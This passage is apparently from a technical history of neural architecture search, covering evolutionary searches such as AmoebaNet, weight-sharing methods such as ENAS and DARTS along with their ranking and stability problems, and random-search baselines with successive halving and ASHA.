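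## Evolution on hundreds of machines (2017 to 2018)

Zoph and Le's controller had to learn from thousands of scores which choices tend to work. An evolutionary search instead keeps a population of trained networks and makes each new candidate by changing one that has done well. The 2015 search for recurrent networks worked similarly but started from the LSTM and the GRU. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) investigated how far evolution could get starting from almost nothing in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*.

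### Starting from a single layer

The population held 1,000 networks. All of them started as the same single layer with no convolutions, which is very bad at recognizing images. Then 250 computers, called workers, repeated the same steps for days. Each worker picked two networks at random and compared their validation accuracy. It deleted the worse one, copied the better one, made one random change to the copy, trained it and added it to the population. Since each comparison involved only two networks, no worker had to wait for the others.

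The random change, or mutation, was one of eleven types. Five changed the layout: inserting or removing a convolutional layer, inserting a connection that passes its input on unchanged, and adding or removing a skip connection. Three changed a layer's filter size, stride or number of channels. The other three changed the learning rate, reset the weights, or changed nothing, which gave the network more training. Real and colleagues chose these mutations because they resemble changes a human designer might make. They set no limit on depth, and a layer with 10 channels could mutate to any number from 5 to 20, so the search wasn't confined to sizes that people already knew to work.

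Each child trained for only about 28 passes through the data, too few for a large network. It therefore inherited its parent's weights in every layer whose shape had stayed the same. Training accumulated over many generations this way, and the final network needed no retraining.

The team ran the search five times. The best network, chosen by validation accuracy, reached 94.6% on the CIFAR-10 test images. It made 121 fewer mistakes than the 110-layer ResNet of 2015, but 194 more than the best DenseNet of 2016. The five runs averaged 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, or 40 images. Retraining a single ResNet had given a standard deviation of 16 images, so luck affected the result of a search more than the result of a training run.

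The search space excluded DenseNet. It included the 28-layer Wide ResNet, which has an error of about 4%, but the search never found a network as accurate. Skip connections often appeared during evolution but did not survive selection. Evolution also sometimes stacked convolutions with no nonlinear function between them, which is mathematically the same as using one layer.

A control run, in which workers chose at random which networks to copy and which to delete, reached only 87.3%. This is weaker evidence for evolution than it looks, because the random run did about 450 times less arithmetic than an average evolutionary run. Most of its networks were small and poor, so the machines spent their time on setup. In another control, evolution without inherited weights reached 92.2% with the usual amount of arithmetic.

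Larger populations gave better results in the same number of hours. The number of workers was always a quarter of the population, so these experiments also show that extra machines helped when time was fixed. Real and colleagues explain the effect with a population of two. If one network is better than anything a single mutation away, it wins every contest against its own child, and the search never reaches a better network two mutations away. In a large population, a worse child may survive long enough to have children of its own.

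A larger population still did not let one lineage use improvements from another. The team tried three ways to combine them: mixing the weights of two parents, joining their architectures side by side, and letting a child inherit its architecture from one parent and its mutation probabilities from the other. None improved the results. Human designers routinely combine separate findings, as Yang and colleagues did when they gave the AWD-LSTM a new output layer.

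Liu, Simonyan and colleagues (2017) report in *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* that the search took 11 days on 250 GPUs, or 2,750 GPU-days. That is about an eighth of what Zoph and Le used. The resulting network was less accurate, but the search involved less human help. People had mostly contributed before the search, by designing its building blocks. In *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018), Real acknowledges that a good amount of expert knowledge went into these blocks, such as convolutions and batch normalization, and compares the search to building a house from high-quality bricks.

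### Removing the oldest network instead of the worst

The next search started from much more. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved cells in NASNet's search space, where people had already fixed how the cells stack. Each candidate trained from scratch, with no inherited weights. The algorithm, which became known as aging evolution, is short:

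```
population = empty queue
history = empty list

repeat P times:
    build a random architecture
    train it and record its validation accuracy
    add it to the back of the queue and to the history

until the history holds C candidates:
    draw S members of the population at random, repeats allowed
    parent = the most accurate of those drawn
    child = a copy of the parent with one random mutation
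    train the child from scratch and record its accuracy
    add the child to the back of the queue and to the history
    remove the member at the front of the queue (the oldest)

return the most accurate candidate in the history
```

In the main experiments, P was 100, S was 25 and C was 20,000. Suppose the best of the 25 members drawn has an accuracy of 90%. The program copies that member's two cells and makes one change. It either replaces an operation, for example a pooling step with a separable convolution, or connects an operation to a different input. The child trains for 25 epochs and scores 89.5%. It joins the population anyway, and the oldest member is removed, even if it is the most accurate. The removed member's score stays in the history, so the program can still return that member at the end.

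Drawing 25 members makes the selection strict. The parent comes from the ten best members with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The single best member becomes the parent in about 22% of cycles, so a member that stays the best for all of its 100 cycles will have around 22 children.

The usual version of this algorithm removes the worst of the members drawn. Because scores are noisy, a mediocre architecture with a lucky score can then stay in the population indefinitely and keep producing children. Real and colleagues simulated noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which matched the noise they had seen in training. At that level, the luckiest of 20,000 candidates would score about 4 points too high. Aging evolution soon removes such a network, and its architecture lasts only if its descendants also score well.

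The team regarded this explanation as a conjecture, but they did observe the advantage in experiments. They compared the two versions in five small settings that varied the images and the search space, and aging evolution did significantly better in all but one, where the runs were extremely short. It also did better in a full-scale comparison.

### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on the same hardware

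Earlier comparisons of search strategies had also varied the search space, training and hardware. Real and colleagues removed these differences by running aging evolution, the NASNet team's reinforcement learning and random search with the same code in the same space. Each run tested 20,000 candidates on 450 GPUs over about 7 days, or about 44 candidates per GPU and 3,150 GPU-days. They ran each method five times, using roughly 47,000 GPU-days in total, more than twice the GPU time of the 2016 search. They tuned evolution and reinforcement learning beforehand and left the tuning runs out of the results.

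At full scale, evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, and both clearly beat random search. Evolution was faster, reaching half of the final accuracy in about half the time. In smaller experiments on 450 CPUs, it was ahead in all five settings after 5,000 candidates, and equal or better after 20,000. White and colleagues write that evolution outperformed reinforcement learning in this comparison, and give this as one reason few researchers still use reinforcement learning for architecture search.

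The candidates in these runs were small networks with little training. The team then enlarged the 20 best from each run and trained them fully. *Neural Architecture Search: A Survey* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) reports that random search was about 2 percentage points behind the other two methods before enlargement. About a quarter of that gap remained afterward, when random search's networks had about 4% error on CIFAR-10, against about 3.5% for the others. Zoph and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning led random search by more than 1 point in short training runs, but had not reported whether that lead lasted.

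The remaining half point equals 50 test images and is unlikely to be luck, since it is an average over many networks and five runs. It is what 44 rounds of learning from earlier results gained over a method that could have tested all 20,000 candidates at once. By comparison, DenseNet had improved on the 110-layer ResNet by 3 points in about a year.

Liu and colleagues had measured the same trade-off in a different space. Their program assembled six basic operations into small patterns, and assembled those patterns into a cell. Each candidate took an hour on one GPU, because the program trained it four times and averaged the scores to reduce noise. With 200 GPUs, evolution needed a day and a half:

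| Search | Candidates | Minimum rounds | CIFAR-10 error (%) | ImageNet top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one random cell | 1 | 1 | 4.21 | 21.5 |
| Random search | 200 | 1 | 4.04 | 20.4 |
| Random search | 7,000 | 35 | 3.91 | 21.0 |
| Evolution | 7,000 | 35 | 3.75 | 20.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved cell classified 16 more images correctly than the cell found by a random search of the same size. On ImageNet, it was 0.1 points better than the result of a one-hour random search over 200 candidates. A cell's error varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between training runs, so some of these differences may be noise. An untested random cell came within half a point of the evolved one on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the search space.

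### AmoebaNet at full size

Real and colleagues called their evolved networks AmoebaNets. The best network from the controlled comparison, AmoebaNet-A, had 3.2 million weights and an error rate of 3.34% on CIFAR-10. NASNet-A had 3.3 million weights and an error rate of 3.41%, a difference of seven test images.

The team ran another search for five days on 900 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and increased the number of available operations from 8 to 19. With cutout, the resulting AmoebaNet-B set a CIFAR-10 record of 2.13% error. The best hand-designed network then, a PyramidNet trained with a regularization method called ShakeDrop, had 2.31%. An AmoebaNet-B of the PyramidNet's size, about 26 million weights, had 2.21%, or ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test images.

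The best-known result is 83.9% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a record in 2018. Most of the improvement over earlier networks came from size:

| Network | Designed by | Weights (millions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | hand | 146 | 82.7 |
| NASNet-A | search | 89 | 82.7 |
| AmoebaNet-A | search | 87 | 82.8 |
| AmoebaNet-A, scaled up | search | 469 | 83.9 |

At similar size, the evolved cells were 0.1 points better than those from reinforcement learning. The other 1.1 points came from putting the same cells in a network with more than five times as many weights. The comparison includes no NASNet-A or SENet of that size, so it is unclear whether the record required the evolved cells.

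The evolved cells had a clearer advantage in small networks. The hand-designed MobileNetV2 had reached 74.7% accuracy with 585 million multiply-adds, passing the small NASNet-A's 74.0%. AmoebaNet-A reached 75.5% with the same amount of computation as MobileNetV2.

### How long a line of descent can be

Evolution is partly sequential, because a network can't be selected as a good parent until it has a score. In the search that started from single layers, each convolutional layer required a separate mutation, so a network with 15 of them had at least 15 ancestors. The 2017 paper shows three ancestors of its best network but does not give the number of generations between them.

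In the 2018 comparison, seven days on 450 GPUs allowed an average of 3.8 hours per candidate, so a line of descent could be about 44 generations long at average speed. The two cells together involve 40 choices, by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's count, and each mutation changes one of them, so 44 generations are just enough to change every choice once. Extra GPUs would have allowed more lines of descent in the same week but would not have made them longer.

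Because every GPU is kept busy, the population also changes while a candidate trains. In that time, the other 449 GPUs finish about 449 more candidates, enough to replace a population of 100 more than four times. By the time an average child joins the population, its parent and everything its parent competed against have gone. Candidates also join in the order they finish, not the order in which the program proposed them. Scott, Coletti and colleagues call this reordering "selection lag" in *Avoiding Excess Computation in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*.

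The reshuffling favors networks that train quickly. If one candidate takes ten hours and others take one, a line of fast candidates can go through ten generations before the slow one has a score. Karns and Desell (2025), in *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, simulated a search with two equally good solutions, one surrounded by candidates that were faster to test. In a million runs per condition, they confirmed an earlier finding that the search tends toward the fast side. The earlier researchers had found no such bias when all candidates scored the same, so it arises from speed and selection together.

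This may have helped AmoebaNet. The evolved networks needed much less computation than those from reinforcement learning, and Real and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that fast networks had "reproduced" more often. However, the same pressure works against architectures that perform better but train slowly, as very deep networks did in 2015.

Waiting for a whole batch to finish removes the head start of fast candidates but leaves processors idle. Scott and colleagues instead let a candidate have children while it was still being tested. In a simulation where the better candidate took 100 times as long to test as the others, this cut the median time for its copies to take over the population from 621.5 to 505.5 time units. The method made no significant difference when they evolved a controller for a simulated racing car.

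## Sharing weights to make search cheap (2018 to 2019)

The NASNet search trained 20,000 candidates for an average of 2.4 GPU-hours each. It kept only each candidate's validation accuracy and discarded the trained weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, identified this as the main waste. Many candidates had parts in common, such as the same filter applied to the same input, yet the search trained every candidate from random starting weights. The evolutionary search of 2017 had avoided some of this work by letting a child inherit its parent's weights. Pham and colleagues, who included Zoph and Le, went further and made all candidates share a single set of weights.

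### ENAS: candidates as paths through one network

Their method, ENAS, starts from one large graph that contains every operation and connection a candidate network can use. Each operation has its own weights, and a candidate is a path through the graph that uses the weights along it. In the search for a recurrent cell, for example, the graph had 12 nodes, each of which took its input from one earlier node and applied one of four simple functions. This allows about 10¹⁵ cells. But the weights in this graph belong to the connections, and 12 nodes form only 66 pairs, so one GPU can hold the weights for all the cells at once.

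Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed while the program makes one pass through the training data. For each small batch of images, the controller samples one candidate, and the program updates only the weights on that candidate's path. In the second, the weights stay fixed and the program trains the controller with REINFORCE, as in 2016, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is now the candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation images, which takes a fraction of a second to compute because the candidate needs no training of its own.

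These scores are noisy. For a network that is right 90% of the time, accuracy on 128 images has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. But the CIFAR-10 search alternated the phases for 310 passes, with 2,000 controller steps per pass, so the controller learned from about 620,000 steps, compared with 12,800 scores in 2016. At the end, the controller proposes several candidates, and the program picks the one that scores highest on a single validation batch and trains it from scratch.

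ENAS took 11.5 hours on one GPU to find its cells. A network built from them, with 4.6 million weights and trained with cutout, reached 2.89% error on CIFAR-10. A NASNet-A with 3.3 million weights reached 2.65%, which is 24 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images. Pham and colleagues attributed the gap to NASNet's last step, which was to fully train many candidates before choosing one.

### One-shot models

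Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018) removed the controller in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*. Suppose one position in a network could hold a 3-by-3 filter, a 5-by-5 filter or a pooling step. Their one-shot model contains all three and adds up their outputs. To score the candidate with the 5-by-5 filter, the program sets the other two outputs to zero. Each additional position multiplies the number of candidates but adds only a few operations to the model.

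Parts of a network that always train together come to depend on one another, so removing some of them can ruin the predictions. Bender and colleagues therefore switched off random paths during training. If an operation had k inputs, they dropped each one with probability r^(1/k). With r = 0.05, that is 22% for two inputs and 65% for seven, and in both cases all the inputs are dropped 5% of the time. They had to tune r carefully, because most candidates scored very badly when it was too low and the scores bunched together when it was too high.

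The team then scored about 20,000 random candidates at 15 seconds each, which took about 80 GPU-hours. The NASNet search had used 48,000 GPU-hours to evaluate the same number. With shared weights, accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged from 30% to 90%, while the same kinds of candidates reached 92.0% to 94.5% when trained separately. Bender and colleagues suggest that the range is wider with shared weights because the shared network comes to rely on its most useful operations, so candidates without them do disproportionately badly. In support of this, they found that candidates whose predictions stayed close to those of the nearly complete network were more accurate.

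The gain in accuracy was modest. At one size, a sample of ten top-ranked candidates averaged 95.5%, against 95.0% for ten random ones, but the top-ranked candidates had about 1.6 times as many weights. Keeping every operation switched on gave 95.6% without any search, but required nearly twice as many weights as the top-ranked candidates.

### DARTS: making the choice of operation continuous

Zoph and Le had needed reinforcement learning because they had no derivative to follow. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, created a derivative by letting the network use all the options at once, in adjustable proportions. DARTS stands for differentiable architecture search. On each edge, or connection between two nodes of a cell, the network computes a weighted mixture of the candidate operations:

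ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

The numbers α are the architecture parameters, and pₒ is an operation's share of the mixture. A small change in α changes the network's output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture in the same way as the weights w. The two have different objectives:

minimize L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) minimizes L_train(w, α) over w

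L_train and L_val are the losses (the measures of error that training reduces) on the training and validation sets. The weights should fit the training images, and the architecture should be the one whose trained weights do best on the validation images. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted α and w together on all the data, the cells had 3.56% or 4.16% error, depending on the procedure, compared with 2.76% for the two-level version. They suspected that α had overfitted.

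Solving this exactly would mean training the network to completion after every change in α, which is the expense that the method is supposed to avoid. DARTS replaces the full training with a single step of size ξ:

w\*(α) ≈ w′ = w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α)

By the chain rule, the gradient for the architecture is then

∇_α L_val(w′, α) − ξ ∇²_{α,w} L_train(w, α) · ∇_{w′} L_val(w′, α)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the mixture. The second is the indirect effect, since a different mixture would also have changed the last training step. The second term contains a matrix with a row for every architecture parameter and a column for every weight, which would take far too long to compute. DARTS shifts the weights slightly in both directions along ∇_{w′} L_val, computes ∇_α L_train at each of the two points, and divides the difference by the distance between them. This second-order version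 needs only a few extra passes through the network. The first-order version sets ξ to 0, which removes the second term. It is faster but did somewhat worse, with 3.00% error. The program alternates between one step on α and one step on w. Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that this converges.

### One edge with three operations

Suppose an edge can hold a convolution, a skip connection or a pooling step, and each outputs a single number instead of an image. The input is 0.6. The skip connection outputs 0.6, the pooling step outputs 0.3, and the convolution multiplies the input by a weight of 1.5 to give 0.9. All three α start at 0, so each operation has a share of one third and the mixture is 0.6. If the correct output for a validation example is 1, half the squared error gives a loss of 0.08.

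The gradient for each αₒ is pₒ · (ō − 1) · (o(x) − ō). An operation therefore gains if its output would pull the mixture toward the right answer. With a step size of 5, much larger than in practice, one first-order step gives:

| Operation | Output | Gradient | New α | New share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Skip connection | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Pooling | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 27 |

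The mixture is now 0.64 and the loss 0.065. Next, the program adjusts the convolution's weight on a training example. If that example has the same input and answer, the convolution's larger share also makes its weight improve faster. The second-order version accounts for this benefit when it sets α, but the first-order version does not.

When the search ends, the program converts the mixture into an ordinary network. For each node in an image cell, it keeps the two strongest operations that come from different earlier nodes and deletes the rest. If the search stopped here and kept this edge, the program would choose the convolution, which has only 40% of the mixture, and the edge's output would rise from 0.64 to 0.9. The final network can therefore behave quite differently from the mixture whose loss the search reduced. Liu and colleagues discarded the search weights and trained a larger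 network of the chosen cells from scratch.

On CIFAR-10, with cutout and 3.3 million weights, that network had 2.76% error. The NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A cells had 2.83% and 3.12% error when the team trained them in the same way. On ImageNet, however, the DARTS cell reached 73.3% top-1 accuracy, while the hand-designed MobileNetV2 reached 74.7% with about the same computation.

For language, DARTS found a recurrent cell with a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank. The hand-designed AWD-LSTM with several softmaxes scored 56.0, and 54.4 after a final round of fine-tuning. On WikiText-2 the DARTS cell scored 69.6 and the hand-designed model 63.3, so the new cell transferred as poorly as the searched cell of 2016. Pham and colleagues had reported 55.8 for their recurrent cell on Penn Treebank, but Liu and colleagues got 58.6 when they trained it in their own setup.

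### What the cheaper searches cost

The table compares the searches on CIFAR-10. All errors except the first are for small networks trained with cutout.

| Search | Hardware | GPU-days | Weights (millions) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 800 GPUs | 22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65 |
| NASNet-A | 500 GPUs | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-A | 450 GPUs | 3,150 | 3.1 | 3.12 |
| ENAS | 1 GPU | 0.45 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
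| DARTS, first-order | 1 GPU | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.00 |
| DARTS, second-order | 1 GPU | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76 |

The GPU-days are not strictly comparable, because the hardware differs and the figures cover different things. ENAS and DARTS both ran on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, but the 4 GPU-days for DARTS cover four searches with different seeds, while the ENAS figure covers one. The DARTS figure excludes 1 GPU-day for choosing among the four results and 1.5 for training the winner. Liu and colleagues trained the winner ten times to measure the effect of chance, which took about 15 GPU-days, and the ImageNet version took another 12. When they ran ENAS eight times and selected the best cell as they had for DARTS, the process took 4 GPU-days and gave 2.91% error. None of the figures includes tuning the search methods.

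Even with selection and one final training run, DARTS needed 6.5 GPU-days, about 300 times less than the NASNet search alone. A better way of scoring candidates made nearly all of the parallel hardware unnecessary, while accuracy stayed about the same. The new method is also much more sequential. The 2016 search had about 16 rounds in four weeks, whereas DARTS adjusts the architecture about 19,500 times in a day, going through 25,000 validation images 50 times in batches of 64. Each adjustment is a tiny numerical step that starts from the result of the last. The insights came from the researchers, who also built them up in sequence, starting with inherited weights in 2017, then one set of weights for all candidates, and then a continuous mixture.

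ENAS and DARTS both took their stacked-cell design from NASNet, and a good search space can produce accurate networks even when the search method is weak. The similar accuracies therefore don't prove that the lower-compute searches chose well.

### Shared weights rank candidates poorly

A score computed with shared weights is useful only if it predicts how well a candidate will do with weights of its own. A filter shared by many candidates is a compromise, and it may suit some much better than others. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, measured the effect with Kendall's tau, which is the share of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones.

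To find the true ranking, Yu and colleagues needed search spaces small enough to train every architecture. They trained all 32 recurrent cells with two nodes ten times each, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and then trained shared weights for the same cells ten times. The average tau between the two rankings was −0.004. Single runs ranged from −0.116 to 0.282, so the ranking depended heavily on the seed.

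For images they used NAS-Bench-101, a public table of the accuracies of 423,624 separately trained cells. Tau fell from 0.441 for cells with three nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven, so the ranking got worse as more candidates shared the weights. A tau of 0.195 means that the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. These errors also led the controller to choose worse cells. When ENAS learned from the true accuracies in the table, the cells it chose averaged 93.54% instead of 91.83%. The best cell in the table had 95.06%.

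Bender and colleagues had reported the opposite, a nearly perfect relation between a candidate's accuracy with shared weights and its accuracy after separate training. Yu and colleagues pointed out that Bender's team had trained the one-shot model differently, switching off random paths, and had checked only a small sample. That sample also ranged from very bad candidates to very good ones, and separating bad candidates from good ones is easier than ranking the good ones. Candidates with shared accuracies of 80% to 85% averaged about 94.1% after separate training, and those above 90% averaged about 94.4%, so a search has to choose between candidates that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

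Training candidates separately but for less time also ranks them imperfectly. *FairNAS* (2019) cites an average tau of 0.474 for one such method, so the searches that trained candidates this way probably made many ranking errors too. The paper proposes training all operations equally, so that none looks better just because it was trained more.

Ranking errors are easy to miss because most papers reported only the accuracy of the final network. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) points out that one of several versions of a method would still score best even if the ranking were random. Weight sharing can still help in harder search spaces, where *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found substantial gains over random search.

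### When DARTS chooses skip connections everywhere

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues showed that DARTS could also fail in search spaces that should have been easier than the original. In one space, each edge could hold only a 3-by-3 separable convolution or a skip connection. DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere, which left the networks with few layers that could learn anything. In another, each edge could hold either the convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in the normal cell.

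They also trained all 81 architectures in one search space to find out which was best. DARTS came close to the best one but moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data. The validation error of the mixed network, which the search was meant to reduce, did not get worse even as the architecture that the search would finally produce did.

Part of the explanation is that skip connections help the large mixed network train during the search, even where the final network would do better with a convolution. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, showed that a skip connection can recover from a low share and become dominant. They added an auxiliary skip connection to provide the training benefit, so that this benefit no longer counted in favor of the skip connection being considered for the cell. According to *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), DARTS often chooses nothing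 but skip connections in NAS-Bench-201, a set of 15,625 fully trained cells published by Dong and Yang (2020), but does well in three other search spaces that don't offer skip connections. These results fit the explanation.

Zela and colleagues found another part of the explanation in the final step, when the program rounds the mixture to a single operation. They measured the curvature of the validation loss with respect to α, using the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature is high, raising an operation's share from 40% to 100% can increase the loss a great deal. Across 24 architectures from one of the spaces, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the final test error.

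They tried two main repairs. The first stops the search when the smoothed eigenvalue has grown by more than a third in five passes, and returns the architecture from before the rise. The second, RobustDARTS, uses the four searches that DARTS already ran, but gives each a different amount of regularization and keeps the best result. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in percent:

| Options on each edge | DARTS | Early stopping | RobustDARTS |
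|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84 | 3.01 | 2.78 |
| Convolution, skip | 4.85 | 3.26 | 3.31 |
| Convolution, skip, no connection | 3.34 | 2.74 | 2.51 |
| Convolution, noise | 7.20 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

RobustDARTS beat DARTS in 11 of 12 cases across these four spaces and three image datasets. DARTS often lost even to random search with shared weights, which Li and Talwalkar had introduced. But in the original DARTS space, RobustDARTS did not improve on DARTS on CIFAR-10, with 2.95% error against 2.91% for DARTS. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reduced the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. Zela and colleagues noted that DARTS was well tuned for the benchmarks on which its designers had developed it. Some of its success on those benchmarks therefore reflected human work that is not included in the GPU-days.

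Others disputed the diagnosis. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports that, in searches with seven seeds, the eigenvalue rule seemed to reject good architectures along with bad ones. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) attributes much of the failure to the assumption that the operation with the largest α is the most useful. Its method instead measures how much each operation contributes to the mixed network, and it obtained much better architectures from the same searches. People devised all these repairs by working out why searches had failed.

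### Weight sharing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use shared weights to search for image cells. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (M and Joseph, 2026) keeps a common filter but adds a small learned correction for each input it may receive, so that the shared weights suit each candidate better. The CIFAR search took 1.48 GPU-days on an A100 GPU. M and Joseph then trained the five top-ranked candidates separately for 50 passes, and their order changed, so the ranking problem remains. The final network had 87 million weights and an error of 2.22% at the end of training, no better than AmoebaNet-B's 2.13% in 2018.

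"Once-for-all" training keeps the shared weights instead of discarding them. It trains one large network that contains smaller versions for different devices, and a user can take out any of them without retraining. A version's score with shared weights is therefore its actual accuracy, and there is no retraining to change how the versions rank. The shared weights are still a compromise among versions, however. Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *SOLAR* that performance falls as more versions share the same weights, and they give each version its own output layer to reduce the drop.

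Researchers now apply the same approach to language models. *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (2026) describes a model with about 3 billion weights whose smaller versions have fewer or narrower layers. Each training step updates the full model and three sampled versions, which learn to match the full model's predictions. *Super Apriel* (2026) uses weight sharing to choose between full attention, the Transformer's way of relating each word to the others, and substitutes that need less computation. All the options are trained at the same time, and a separate search then chooses one for each layer.

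Some newer searches by AI agents also use shared weights to score candidates. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) uses one shared network per hospital to give every candidate its starting weights, then trains each candidate briefly. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) goes back to training candidates separately, which is feasible because it tests at most 320 of them.

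## Random search as the test of a search method (2019 to 2020)

Once weight sharing had cut a search to about a day on one GPU, researchers outside the largest laboratories could check how much the search strategy contributed. The simplest check is to choose candidates at random instead. If that works as well as learning from candidates' scores, the learning is unnecessary, and so are the successive rounds it requires.

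The ENAS and DARTS papers had included this comparison only on a small scale. For ENAS, Pham and colleagues trained a single random architecture. For DARTS, Liu and colleagues tested eight random cells on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10, and DARTS beat the best of them. Li and Talwalkar considered such baselines inadequate, so in 2019 they gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS and two ways to use it efficiently.

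### Stopping poor candidates early

One way is to spend little on candidates that start badly. Successive halving trains many random candidates briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. Li and Talwalkar kept the top quarter each time and trained it four times as long. If the program starts with 256 candidates, the schedule is:

| Stage | Candidates | Passes through the data, in total | Passes added in this stage, all candidates |
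|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 192 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 192 |
| 5 | 1 | 256 | 192 |

Surviving candidates resume training where they left off, so the whole schedule takes 1,024 passes. Training all 256 candidates to the end would take 65,536 passes, 64 times as many.

On many processors, this procedure wastes time because each stage has to wait for its slowest candidate. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed the wait with an asynchronous version called ASHA. Whenever a processor becomes free, ASHA looks for a candidate in the top quarter of those that have finished its stage so far, and trains it further. If there is none, it starts a new random candidate. Some promotions are mistakes, because better candidates finish later. Li and colleagues estimate that the first stage wrongly promotes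 roughly √n of its n candidates, a share that shrinks as n grows, from 16 out of 256 to 100 out of 10,000.

ASHA was designed for hundreds of processors and tested with 500. Its designers argue that methods that use earlier scores to choose the next candidate are "inherently sequential", so they get few chances to use those scores when most of the work happens at once. ASHA uses earlier scores only to decide which candidates deserve more training. With enough processors, it can produce a fully trained network in at most twice the time of one full training run. The 2016 controller needed about 16 training runs in succession.

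Early stopping works only if early scores predict final ones, and they often don't. The DARTS team chose its final cell after 100 passes through the training data. Li and Talwalkar ran the DARTS search four times on CIFAR-10 and trained the four resulting cells separately. The cell with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest after 600, and the third-place cell had moved up to first.

### Random search with shared weights

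Li and Talwalkar's other method shares weights as ENAS does, but picks every architecture at random instead of using a controller. After training the shared weights, the program uses them to score 2,000 new random cells for Penn Treebank, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and keeps the best one. As with DARTS, Li and Talwalkar ran the search four times, trained the four winners separately and chose among them.

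Fully training a candidate took 12 GPU-hours on Penn Treebank and 4 on CIFAR-10. ASHA reduced the average to 9 and 19 minutes, and shared weights to 0.2 and 0.8 minutes. In 2 GPU-days, the total cost of DARTS on Penn Treebank, ASHA tested more than 300 cells:

| Model on Penn Treebank | How the cell was chosen | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 random cells, from the DARTS team | chance | 59.4 |
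| ENAS, retrained by the DARTS team | reinforcement learning | 58.6 |
| ENAS, as published | reinforcement learning | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | gradient | 55.7 |
| DARTS, new search | gradient | 55.9 |
| Random search with ASHA | chance | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | chance | 55.5 |
| The same, with other seeds | chance | 56.5 |
| AWD-LSTM | hand | 57.3 |
| AWD-LSTM, training settings tuned with ASHA | hand | 56.3 |

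The published ENAS score in the table comes from Li and Talwalkar and is slightly worse than the 55.8 in Pham and colleagues' paper. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the published score with the released cell and code.

Random search with shared weights had the best score of any searched cell, but its two runs differ by 1.0, five times its lead over the published DARTS result, so this lead doesn't make it better than DARTS. The comparison shows that any advantage of DARTS on this text was too small to detect. Random search also had some human help, since Li and Talwalkar adjusted the training of the shared weights in several steps. Their last setting lowered the average validation perplexity of the four winners from 65.9 to 64.7, but it was 65.4 with new seeds, so part of the improvement was luck.

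The processors may also be useful for tuning hand-designed networks. In the last row, ASHA used 13 GPU-days to search over the training settings of the hand-designed AWD-LSTM, which then performed as well as the published ENAS cell. The AWD-LSTM with several softmaxes, at 54.4, still did better than every searched cell.

On CIFAR-10, DARTS kept a small lead. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs of the chosen cell:

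| Search on CIFAR-10 | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 random cells, from the DARTS team | 3.2 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| Random search with ASHA, over 700 cells | 2.2 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random search with shared weights | 4.3 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |
| DARTS, as published | 3.3 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, new search | 3.3 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |

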